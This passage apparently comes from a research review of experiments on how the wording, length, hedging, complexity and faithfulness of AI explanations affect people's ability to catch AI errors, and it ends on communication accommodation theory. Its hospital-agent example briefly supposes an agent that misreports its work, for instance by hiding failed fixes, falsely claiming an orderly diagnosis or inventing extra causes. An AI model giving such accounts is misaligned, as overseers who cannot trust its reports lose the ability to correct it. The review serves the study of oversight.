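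Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 participants real model explanations and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Participants judged answers to multiple-choice questions from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, or answers to trivia questions from a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also computed each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers or, for trivia, to the statement that its answer was true. Participants did not see these numbers.

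Two comparisons follow. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence matches it. Steyvers and colleagues measured the mismatch by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and computing

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence in group − share right in group|

where ECE stands for expected calibration error. If a group of answers gets an average confidence of 90% and 60% of them are right, that group contributes 0.30 times its share of the answers.

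The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers form two equally wide bell curves, then d' = √2 × z(AUC), which allows a rough comparison with the experiments described earlier.

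| Whose confidence | ECE | AUC | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.96 |
| People, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.32 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.72 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.94 |
| People, default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.37 |
| People, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.781 | 1.10 |
| People, default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 | 0.33 |
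| People, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 | 0.70 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well. People were also badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The gap between people and models in telling right answers from wrong ones is a more consistent finding than the gap in calibration, which was small for GPT-4o (0.165 against 0.141).

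The gap may arise partly because the researchers told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, which gave it little opportunity to express doubt. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model that has committed to an answer then produces text that makes the answer look likely, and they compare this to people's tendency to overrate options they have already chosen.

A second experiment varied length and stated certainty. Each explanation opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or limited to the statement of certainty. Different participants saw explanations of different lengths for the same question, which avoids the main weakness of the study by Friedman and colleagues, where each question had an answer of only one length.

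Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with only a statement of certainty, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference. In signal detection terms, length moved the threshold towards acceptance without changing sensitivity, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Both AUCs are lower than with default explanations, probably because the researchers had assigned "I am sure" and "I am not sure" without regard to the model's confidence.

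Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy. They cite an experiment on scientific peer review in which readers found longer reviews more persuasive even when the information was the same. Participants may instead have read carefully but been unable to use what they read. Few had specialist knowledge, and when participants overruled the AI on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's original answers were right 39% of the time. People who rated their own expertise on a topic above 50% were not detectably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The finding about length therefore applies to readers who cannot judge the content, and a specialist might benefit from a longer explanation.

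### Making the wording informative

Stated certainty strongly affected people's confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which a participant had happened to see the matching phrase. For GPT-3.5, the matching phrase was "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. For all three models, people's AUC moved closer to the model's and their calibration improved (see the matched-wording rows in the table). With GPT-4o, people were better calibrated than the model.

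No participant used a system that always phrased its explanations this way. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the figures look better than they should. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 and the ECE averaged 0.203 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than with default explanations.

The experiment also changed content along with tone. To get an uncertain explanation, the researchers asked the model to write why it was not sure, and it sometimes invented a reason. For one physics question it had answered correctly, the model wrote in the short uncertain version that a different option was right. In a further experiment with 81 participants, the model rewrote its default explanation to sound more or less certain, which keeps the content more constant. People's AUC was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2, so the improvement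 does not seem to depend on invented doubts.

Better judgement of the AI did not make participants' own answers more accurate. Someone who knows that an answer is doubtful but has no way to find a better one can only guess. An overseer is better placed if she can reject the output, send it to a specialist or spend her checking time on it. But wording matched to the model's confidence leads her to accept an error when the model is confidently wrong.

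### Hedges that prompt checking

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. For the second, a random half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the third, a random half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

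First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of participants' final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement to 77.6% and raised accuracy to 67.9%, but neither change was significant. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment does not establish that first-person hedges work better.

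Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right. It could improve accuracy only by changing what participants did next. The table breaks down the study's estimates by whether the AI was right and whether the answer had a hedge, and also gives d' and c.

| Participants saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers rejected | d' | c |
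|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| First-person group, answer without hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answer without hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answer with hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

In both groups, a hedge on an answer made participants less inclined to accept it but increased their sensitivity little, if at all. Yet even on answers without a hedge, sensitivity was higher in these groups than in the group that never saw one. Seeing a few hedges may have made participants more careful with everything the AI told them. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves more often when an answer had a hedge (34.1% of the time, against 23.0%). However, the breakdown by correctness was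 exploratory and rests on eight questions, so differences in sensitivity (d') of this size are only suggestive.

Participants attributed the two hedges to somewhat different causes. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the AI's limitations for the uncertainty, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, and one participant called its answers "very non-committal". People would probably learn to ignore the hedges over time if they stayed random, but each participant used the system only once.

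Even with hedges, participants rejected at most about half of the AI's wrong answers. People without AI avoided the same mistakes 64.7% of the time and had the highest overall accuracy, 74.2%. The AI was wrong on half of the questions, which is an unusually high error rate, so the comparison would be different with a more accurate AI. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, design guidance that draws on the experiment, recommends first-person hedges but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

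### Jargon and long words

Research on how people judge human writing has produced conflicting results about difficult language. Some studies have found that people like explanations to contain more, even when the addition explains nothing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that gave the phenomenon an empty label, such as saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it is a soporific.

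*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes the design of the best-known experiments of this kind, by Weisberg and colleagues. Participants read about a psychological phenomenon and rated how satisfying an explanation of it was. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding. Each explanation had two versions, one of which included neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning. For example, a bad explanation might be that people remember the first items on a list because early items are easier to recall. The neuroscience version would add that brain scans show activity in circuits involved in memory.

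Non-experts rated explanations higher when they included neuroscience. According to the summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, bad explanations gained the most, while experts thought the neuroscience made good ones worse. If people judged AI outputs the same way, jargon would do more harm than length did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Length raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Jargon would also bring the ratings of good and bad explanations closer together, which would lower sensitivity, the ability to tell them apart.

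Mathematics may have a similar effect. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) found that readers tended to judge a research abstract as higher quality when it included an irrelevant equation.

Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that most attempts to replicate the effect of neuroscience on how people judge explanations, and a related effect of brain images, had failed. In their two experiments, people found a neuroscience study sound and persuasive when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the identical study when it did not. A manager who already expects the agent's fix to work may therefore find its technical language more convincing than a colleague who doubts it.

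However, Oppenheimer (2006) found in *Consequences of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity* that needlessly long words make an author seem less intelligent. He attributed this to fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. Readers who struggle with a text tend to hold that against its author. Hosking and colleagues cite a related finding that listeners find non-native speakers less credible.

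These findings may be compatible, because the experiments changed texts in different ways. The neuroscience and the equation were added to the explanation, so a reader who did not understand them could skim them and follow the rest as easily as before. Needlessly long words replace short ones throughout the text, so the reader cannot avoid the extra work. Technical language might then raise trust as long as the reader can still follow the main point, and lower it when she cannot.

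Readers may also judge difficult language differently when the subject seems to require it. In a study of online medical advice by Toma and D'Angelo, people could distinguish doctors' advice from lay people's, and they took longer words as a sign of expertise. A doctor has a reason to write "hypertension", but a writer has no reason to replace "use" with "utilise". The participants also judged different things: explanations in Weisberg's study and authors' intelligence in Oppenheimer's. A reader could think an explanation is sound even if its author seems pompous.

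None of these experiments separates the effect of technical terms from that of needlessly long words. The complex style in Hosking's experiment called for both. If technical terms raise trust and needlessly long words lower it, the two effects could have cancelled out, producing similar error estimates for simple and complex text. A direct test would keep the agent's diagnosis the same and compare three versions of its explanation: a plain one, one with an added irrelevant sentence about how databases store time zones, and one with longer synonyms in place of ordinary words. If both effects are real, overseers would approve the second version more often than the plain one and the third less often.

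### Specific detail as evidence of knowledge

In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from a few words how much someone knows. They had 100 people describe pictures from categories such as basketball, classic rock and film directors, and answer 30 quiz questions about each category. Another 160 people, the evaluators, saw descriptions by two people from the first group and guessed which of them had scored higher on the quiz. The evaluators also took the quizzes.

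The descriptions had a median length of seven words, but evaluators chose correctly 65% of the time from one description each and 74% from twelve. The researchers estimated that even someone who knew the results of half the quiz could predict the other half only 79% of the time, so 74% is close to the practical limit. Accuracy in a two-way choice is on the same scale as AUC, and 65% and 74% are both higher than the 0.59 to 0.60 for people who judged default AI explanations.

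Specific statements were a more useful cue to people's knowledge than length. More knowledgeable people did not clearly write more words, but they included more specific statements, such as the name of the person in the picture or of a book he had written. Those who scored above 90% on the quiz made about three times as many specific statements per picture as those who scored below 50%.

Bower and colleagues then estimated how much one more specific statement by person A, true or false, changed the log-odds that A was the more knowledgeable of the two:

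log-odds = constant + 0.22 × (A's extra specific statements) − 0.26 × (A's extra false statements)

A false statement counts in both terms, so its net effect is 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04, which is almost nothing. A similar model of the evaluators' choices had weights of 0.32 and −0.36 × θ, where θ is the evaluator's quiz score. The table gives the net weights.

| | One more true statement | One more false statement |
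|---|---|---|
| Actual evidence that A knew more | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Weight given by an evaluator who scored 50% | +0.32 | +0.14 |
| Weight given by an evaluator who scored 75% | +0.32 | +0.05 |
| Weight given by an evaluator who scored 90% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Evaluators who knew little gave people credit for false details, while the most knowledgeable gave almost no credit for them. The evaluators with little knowledge, who most resemble the hospital manager, still did reasonably well, mainly because only about 14% of the specific statements were false. The instructions had told people to describe a picture in general terms if they knew nothing specific about it.

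A language model can supply a name, a date or a function call whether or not that detail is correct. Bower and colleagues warn that fluency and detail may mislead people who read AI text, and cite research on AI search engines whose fluent answers often contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. Their evaluators compared two people, whereas an overseer usually has to judge different outputs from one system. The same model writes the explanations for its right and wrong outputs, so evidence of its broad programming knowledge does not show which of its fixes work. Detail would help an overseer identify the working fixes only if the model gave less of it when it was wrong, which developers could measure on tasks with known answers.

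## When an explanation does not fit its reader or its subject

An explanation that suits a programmer may not suit the hospital manager. An explanation can also misrepresent the thing it explains, for example when the agent names one cause for a fault that had three, or misrepresent how the system actually worked, as when the agent describes an orderly diagnosis that never took place. These mismatches can occur separately, so an explanation that names one cause may suit the manager and still be false.

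The evidence comes from research on science communication, the psychology of explanation and people who use AI advice. None of it comes from overseers whose judgments determined how an AI system was trained or whether it was approved.

### Text that is too hard or too easy

People who get an explanation they can't easily follow often behave as if they had none. In the maze experiments, participants given written directions accepted wrong answers about as often as those given no explanation. *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (XAI means explainable AI), by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, cites an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which larger representations of a model led people to answer questions less accurately and less confidently.

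Text that is too easy may instead make readers rely too much on their own judgement. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which people without medical training read arguments for medical claims, either full of technical terms or with those terms put into everyday words. Readers of the everyday version agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgement of it more and felt less need to ask an expert, a result known as the easiness effect. Understanding the text may have led them to think they understood the subject well enough to judge it, although the medical question was equally difficult in both versions.

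Most of those experiments used invented claims, so readers had no opinion beforehand. In 2021, Scharrer and colleagues instead tested 43 students who firmly believed that humans are causing climate change. Each student read four short texts. Two explained climate change by a human cause (methane emissions or the clearing of forests) and two by a natural one (solar cycles or changes in the earth's orbit). In each pair, one text was easy and the other technical. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, with the change in agreement added.

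| | Human cause, easy | Human cause, technical | Natural cause, easy | Natural cause, technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Change | +0.05 | −0.51 | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Author's credibility | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

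Scharrer and colleagues conclude that easy wording matters only when a claim fits what the reader already believes. The last three rows support this. The agreement ratings support it less clearly, because the groups of claims already differed a little before anyone read the texts. Measured as a change in agreement, the advantage of easy over technical wording was nearly the same for human causes (0.56 points) and natural ones (0.46).

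The natural causes were also the wrong answers, so easy wording seems to have raised agreement with wrong claims about as much as with sound ones. In signal detection terms, this would be a shift towards acceptance rather than a gain in sensitivity. The estimates are rough because there were 43 participants, who also didn't have to act on their agreement ratings. The last row is still worrying for oversight, because a manager who expects the agent's fix to work and finds the explanation easy may approve a change that she would otherwise have sent to a programmer.

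People's tendency to find easy texts more persuasive than hard ones has been difficult to remove. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, review earlier attempts to weaken it by telling readers that the topic is complex or controversial, attributing the text to a source with little credibility, or adding a warning that fact-checkers dispute the content. The warnings made people more sceptical overall, but easy texts remained more persuasive. In their own experiment, 179 participants watched animated summaries of research. The plain versions seemed more credible and left viewers more confident that they could evaluate the study. Showing viewers a video about the bias beforehand made no difference.

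Some studies that Salzmann and colleagues review found the opposite, that readers judged texts with references and details of method more credible. This resembles the finding that people can mistake jargon for knowledge.

Hard text led people to defer in both the maze and the climate experiments, to the AI in the former and to an expert in the latter. Maze participants had to answer, and the AI's suggestion was their only help. The students in the climate experiments could withhold agreement without penalty, and the questionnaire offered an expert as an alternative. An overseer who can refer a case to a specialist might therefore be safer with an explanation that is clearly too hard for her than with one that is deceptively easy. If she can only approve or reject, and has other cases waiting, the hard explanation may lead her to approve. No experiment described here varied whether people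 could refer a decision to someone else.

### Readers with different levels of skill

Educational psychologists have found that guidance which helps beginners can hinder people who already know the material, because they have to read it and reconcile it with what they know. They call this the expertise reversal effect. A programmer reviewing the agent's fix does not need three sentences on what a time zone is, and may overlook the important sentence that appears alongside them.

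Something similar may hold for AI explanations, though the evidence is limited. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) built a system that simplifies the reasoning of a program that detects events such as illegal fishing. They showed its explanations to 123 members of the public and five industry experts. The experts did not need the background knowledge in the longer explanations, while its value to the public varied with the scenario and the person. Five experts is a very small sample, and participants rated how satisfying the explanations were, not whether the program was right.

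Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, measured verdicts. Their 274 participants identified the bird species in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. For each photograph they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on 7 of the 12. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other groups also saw a heat map, two similar photographs from the AI's training data, or both.

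Because participants answered twice, Casolin and colleagues could separate the influence of the advice from what people would have said anyway. They computed two shares for each participant:

reliance on the AI = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where only the AI was right at first

self-reliance = own right answers kept / cases where only the participant was right at first

The table shows the averages and the d' and c values computed from them. The conversion is crude because the two shares come from different photographs, but it allows a comparison between the groups.

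| Participants saw | Reliance on the AI | Self-reliance | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 0.99 | −0.72 |
| Heat map | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.55 | −0.71 |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.79 | −0.42 |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.61 | −0.30 |

Everyone favoured their own answer, but people who saw similar photographs did so less. They took more of the AI's good advice than people who saw only heat maps, and gave up more of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant. No kind of explanation made people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones than seeing the answer alone, although with about 70 people per group, the differences in d', which measures this ability, could be due to chance.

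Casolin and colleagues then split participants by whether their first answers were less accurate than the AI. The less accurate participants improved in every group, by an estimated 1.9 to 21.1 percentage points with no explanation, 0.6 to 17.3 with heat maps and 5.6 to 22.0 with similar photographs (99% intervals), and 1.4 to 14.7 with both (95% interval). Participants who started at least as accurate as the AI improved detectably only when they saw no explanation, by 0.2 to 10.0 points (90% interval).

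Much of the pattern that seems to show explanations helping weaker participants and hindering stronger ones would appear even if everyone responded to the advice in the same way. Someone who starts with 5 right answers out of 12 has seven mistakes that the AI might correct and is worse at the task than the AI, while someone who starts with 9 has only three mistakes and is better than the AI. The weaker participants also improved without any explanation.

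The measures of reliance are more informative because they count only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. Among the stronger participants, similar photographs raised reliance on good advice by 1.6 to 28.6 points compared with heat maps and lowered self-reliance by 0.9 to 21.8 points (90% intervals). Casolin and colleagues found no such differences among the weaker participants. They analysed the two groups separately and after seeing the data, so the experiment does not establish that the groups differ. If the difference is real, the photographs influenced the stronger participants more, towards both right and wrong answers, perhaps because those participants paid more attention to them.

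An earlier experiment with birds, by Morrison and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. According to Casolin and colleagues, experts were more easily misled when the AI was wrong but showed examples that matched its answer, while faulty explanations did more harm to people who knew little about birds. Expertise may protect an evaluator from explanations that make no sense, but not from sensible ones that support a wrong answer.

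### Complex events and the wish for complex explanations

An explanation can suit its reader and still have too many or too few causes for the event. People judge how many causes it needs partly by how complicated the event looks. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people find an explanation satisfying when it is about as complex as what it explains. In their studies, participants predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, wrote explanations themselves and rated explanations by others. According to Blom and colleagues, the simple scenarios gave one relevant detail about the event and the complex scenarios gave three. Participants preferred more complex explanations, especially for the complex scenarios.

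A complicated event can have a simple cause. One wrong character in a settings file could make a hospital's booking system move appointments, send duplicate reminders and show doctors as absent. A manager who sees all these faults may expect an explanation with several parts. She might be unsatisfied if an agent accurately reports the single cause, and might think it thorough if it invents two more.

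Bayes' rule shows when a more complex explanation deserves belief:

odds of A over B = P(A) / P(B) × P(symptoms | A) / P(symptoms | B)

Suppose explanation A is a time-zone error alone, and explanation B is the same error plus an unrelated fault in the reminder service. If each fault is independently present in 2% of systems like this one, A is about 50 times as likely as B before anyone looks at the symptoms. If B would produce all the symptoms 90% of the time and A only 9% of the time, seeing them reduces that ratio by a factor of 10, so A is still about five times as likely as B. If A would produce them only 0.9% of the time, B is about twice as likely as A.

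Few readers have the numbers to calculate how probable an explanation is. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* argues that people use shortcuts instead, taking simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. Either shortcut can fail. *Inside Ockham's Razor* lists several studies in which people still preferred the simpler explanation when the complex one was more probable. Complexity matching therefore describes which explanations people like, but matching the apparent complexity of an event does not make an explanation more likely to be true.

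The study by Liedeker and colleagues shows how such preferences can also affect judgements of the AI. Its 280 participants rated explanations of a model's credit risk predictions. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three facts about the applicant. Participants rated explanations with two or three facts as understandable more than 80% of the time, and slightly more often with two, compared with less than 75% of the time for explanations with one. They rated the detail as sufficient about 35% of the time with one fact and 60% of the time with three.

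Participants also rated whether the prediction was accurate, and Liedeker and colleagues report a very similar pattern in those ratings. But the longer and shorter explanations covered the same 12 applicants, so the predictions were no more accurate when the explanation mentioned more facts. The model was right only about two thirds of the time across its whole dataset. The "sweet spot" of medium complexity that Liedeker and colleagues identify is therefore where people are most pleased with an explanation, and an overseer may also be too trusting there.

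### Simpler explanations and the system's real workings

Simplifying an explanation can make it less faithful. Researchers on explainable AI say that an explanation loses completeness when it leaves out things that influenced the output, and soundness when it includes things that are untrue of the system. If the agent tried five fixes and reports only the one that passed the tests, its account is incomplete. If it also says, falsely, that it had suspected the time zone from the start, the account is unsound too. The manager can sometimes repair an omission by asking a question, but an untrue statement gives her no reason to ask.

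Researchers often explain an opaque model with a simpler one that imitates it, called a surrogate. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original:

fidelity = cases where surrogate and AI agree / all cases

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) at Cardiff University used decision trees as surrogates in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*. A decision tree is a chain of questions, such as "is the alcohol value above 50?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The 57 participants, all psychology students, learned to classify wines by region from seven measured properties, a task that an AI was said to do almost perfectly. Some participants had no tree, and the others had a tree one, two or three questions deep.

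Having a tree made participants clearly more accurate, but its depth made little difference to their accuracy. Participants with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long to decide as those with the shallowest. They also trusted the AI more and rated their own understanding higher. Participants whose tree had one or two questions trusted the AI less than those with no tree.

A deeper tree can imitate the AI more closely but takes more work to read, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of fidelity from the added difficulty of complexity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy had reached a ceiling because participants put it before speed, much as in the alien-recommendation experiments by Lage and colleagues. They also suggest that the higher trust may have arisen because people who have worked hard with a tree rate it highly to justify the effort. Participants felt that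 they understood the AI better but did not become noticeably better at the task.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the faithfulness of explanations while keeping their complexity the same. They showed 200 participants randomly fluctuating curves, each with an added peak or valley. A simulated AI assigned each curve to class A or B depending on which had been added. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the AI's explanation, a heat map over the curve, to know where to look. For one group, the highlighted region exactly matched the part that had decided the class. For the other groups, the researchers moved it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that part.

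After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 new ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards they described in their own words what the AI based its classifications on.

| Overlap | Predictions correct | Participants who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

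Accuracy was significantly lower when the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. It did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, perhaps because it had little room left to fall. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 points and a 95% interval from a drop of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, while many others stayed close to guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody scored above 75%. Average accuracy fell at these levels because participants no longer worked out the rule, rather than because everyone did slightly worse.

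With fully correct heat maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although the group's predictions were little better than chance.

The results may not fully apply to written explanations. A moved highlight points to the wrong place, which makes the explanation less sound, whereas a simplified summary may only leave things out. Every group saw a heat map, so the low scores at 70% could mean either that misplaced highlights mislead people or only that they don't help. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so participants had no errors to catch.

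### Whether a poor fit makes oversight worse

A poor fit most clearly affects comprehension. Baer's participants could no longer predict the AI when its explanation was too far from the real cause of the output. Excess complexity has less consistent effects. It lowered accuracy in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, but Lage's participants and the Cardiff students mostly took longer and still reached the right answer.

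People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to how well they can predict the AI. Across the groups in Baer's study, the correlation between the two was at most 0.24. It was as high as 0.43 when the heat maps were fully correct, and mostly vanished when they were not. Ratings were therefore least informative when the explanation was misleading, and an overseer has no independent way of knowing when that is the case.

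An explanation can help people understand an AI while making them worse at detecting its errors. Casolin's participants also had to predict the AI's answers to four new photographs from the explanations alone. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw similar photographs scored 33.6 points higher on this task than people who saw heat maps, give or take 21.0. Yet similar photographs also led people to abandon more of their own right answers. If the AI mistakes one species for another and displays two convincing pictures of the wrong species, the reader can tell exactly what the AI's answer is and may be persuaded by it. Participants who knew the apartment formula were likewise better at prediction and worse at correction.

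Both poorly matched and well-matched explanations can therefore degrade oversight. An explanation with misplaced content leaves the overseer unable to understand the system, while one that suits her perfectly may persuade her to accept a wrong output or stop asking for help. These studies mostly found changes in how readily people accept a claim, and none showed that matching an explanation to its reader raises sensitivity, the ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. Matching explanations to their audience is reasonable if the aim is comprehension, but the idea that it helps overseers catch more errors is still a hypothesis.

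### An experiment that could decide it

A direct test would vary the evaluator's expertise, the complexity of the explanation and the correctness of the output independently. For the hospital's agent, 50 programmers and 50 managers could each judge 40 fixes, half of them wrong. Each fix would come with either a plain or a technical explanation, assigned at random so that every fix appeared with both. If fit improves error detection, programmers should discriminate better with technical explanations and managers with plain ones. The quantity to estimate is

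fit effect = [d'(programmers, technical) − d'(programmers, plain)] − [d'(managers, technical) − d'(managers, plain)]

Suppose the four values of d' are 1.5, 1.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in that order. The fit effect is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If plain wording only makes managers more willing to approve, their c will rise with plain explanations and the fit effect will be close to 0. At a d' of about 1, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fit effect of 0.5 if people in each group responded alike. In practice their responses will differ, so the experiment would need more participants to reach 80%.

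Both versions of an explanation would have to make the same claims about the fault. Otherwise, a difference in faithfulness could be mistaken for a difference in complexity, as may have happened with the Cardiff trees. The wrong fixes and the accounts of them should come from the agent itself, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A group given no explanations would show whether a good fit helps or a poor fit harms. The researchers should record whether participants ran a test or opened the code. They should ask about comprehension and satisfaction only after the verdict, because the questions might prompt people to check.

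Of the experiments described here, Morrison's comes closest to this test. It varied participants' expertise, how assertively the AI gave its advice and whether the explanations were correct, and some of its explanations were written descriptions of a bird's features. It did not vary the explanations' complexity, and the AI was considerably more accurate than many participants, so accepting all its advice was a good strategy for them. The experiment would cover most of the test if each description had a plain and a technical version and the AI erred more often.

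## Accommodation theory and its evidence from human conversation

A programmer who explains a software fault to another programmer and then to a hospital manager will usually word it differently the second time. The social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues have developed communication accommodation theory since the early 1970s to explain when and why people make such adjustments and how listeners respond. *A new approach to the dynamics of speech* gives the examples of people using simpler grammar with children, speaking more formally to superiors and slowing down for foreigners. Most of the research concerns people talking to other people, and the listeners were not checking anyone's work.

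According to *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005), the theory began because sociolinguists described how speech varied between settings without explaining why. The early version, speech accommodation theory, dealt mainly with accents and choice of language. By 1987 it also covered non-verbal behaviour, and Giles and his colleagues renamed it communication accommodation theory.

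### Becoming more or less alike

Convergence means becoming more like the other party in style, divergence means becoming less like them, and maintenance means keeping one's usual style whatever the other party does. People can converge on many features at once or only a few. These features include speech rate, pauses, accent, length of turns and density of information. People can also converge on one feature while diverging on another. In one study of mixed-sex conversations, women moved towards men in how much they said and how often they interrupted, but away from them in how much they laughed.

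*Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) describes the best-known demonstration of divergence. Adults learning Welsh in a language laboratory heard survey questions from a speaker with a very English accent. When he asked why they were studying "a dying language with a dismal future", they answered with broader Welsh accents than they used for a neutral question. One woman said nothing for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude Welsh verb into the microphone.

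Divergence depends strongly on the circumstances. In a similar experiment in Belgium, a French-speaking Belgian asked Flemish students questions in English. About half switched to Flemish in their answers, but only when the experimenter had stressed that they and the speaker belonged to different groups and the speaker was known to be hostile to Flemish aims. In a follow-up, nearly all the students switched when the speaker also asked his threatening question in French. Maintaining one's own language can be just as pointed. Giles (2016) reports in *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* that when a researcher asked bilingual pedestrians in Montreal for directions in French, nearly half of the English speakers replied in English.

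### Being understood and managing social distance

According to the theory, people make these adjustments from two motives. The cognitive motive is to be understood or to keep the conversation efficient. The affective motive is to manage social distance, by seeming closer to the other person or asserting a separate identity. Convergence and divergence can each serve either motive. For example, a therapist may say less so that a patient says more, and a bilingual speaker may exaggerate a foreign accent so that listeners attribute any rudeness to unfamiliarity with the language.

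The motives can also conflict. Gallois and colleagues predict that a speaker who mainly wants to fit in will accommodate even if the listener understands less as a result. A programmer who wants the manager's approval might leave out a technical detail she needs, because including it would make him sound like an outsider.

Some evidence fits the idea that people converge to win approval. Speakers who scored higher on a test of the need for social approval converged more to their partner's loudness and pauses. In a role-playing study of a bilingual workplace in Quebec, foremen converged more to managers than to workers. But people also have practical reasons to please those with power over them. Salespeople in Taiwan converged more to customers than customers did to them, and they may have been seeking a sale more than approval. Giles and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have largely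 inferred the approval motive from the effects of convergence.

### Adjusting to what the listener can understand

Imitating how a listener talks is often not the best way to be understood. A manager may write long reports full of hospital terms, but a programmer who copied that style would not make a software fault any clearer. In the late 1980s, researchers therefore added strategies to the theory that respond to what the listener needs rather than how she talks.

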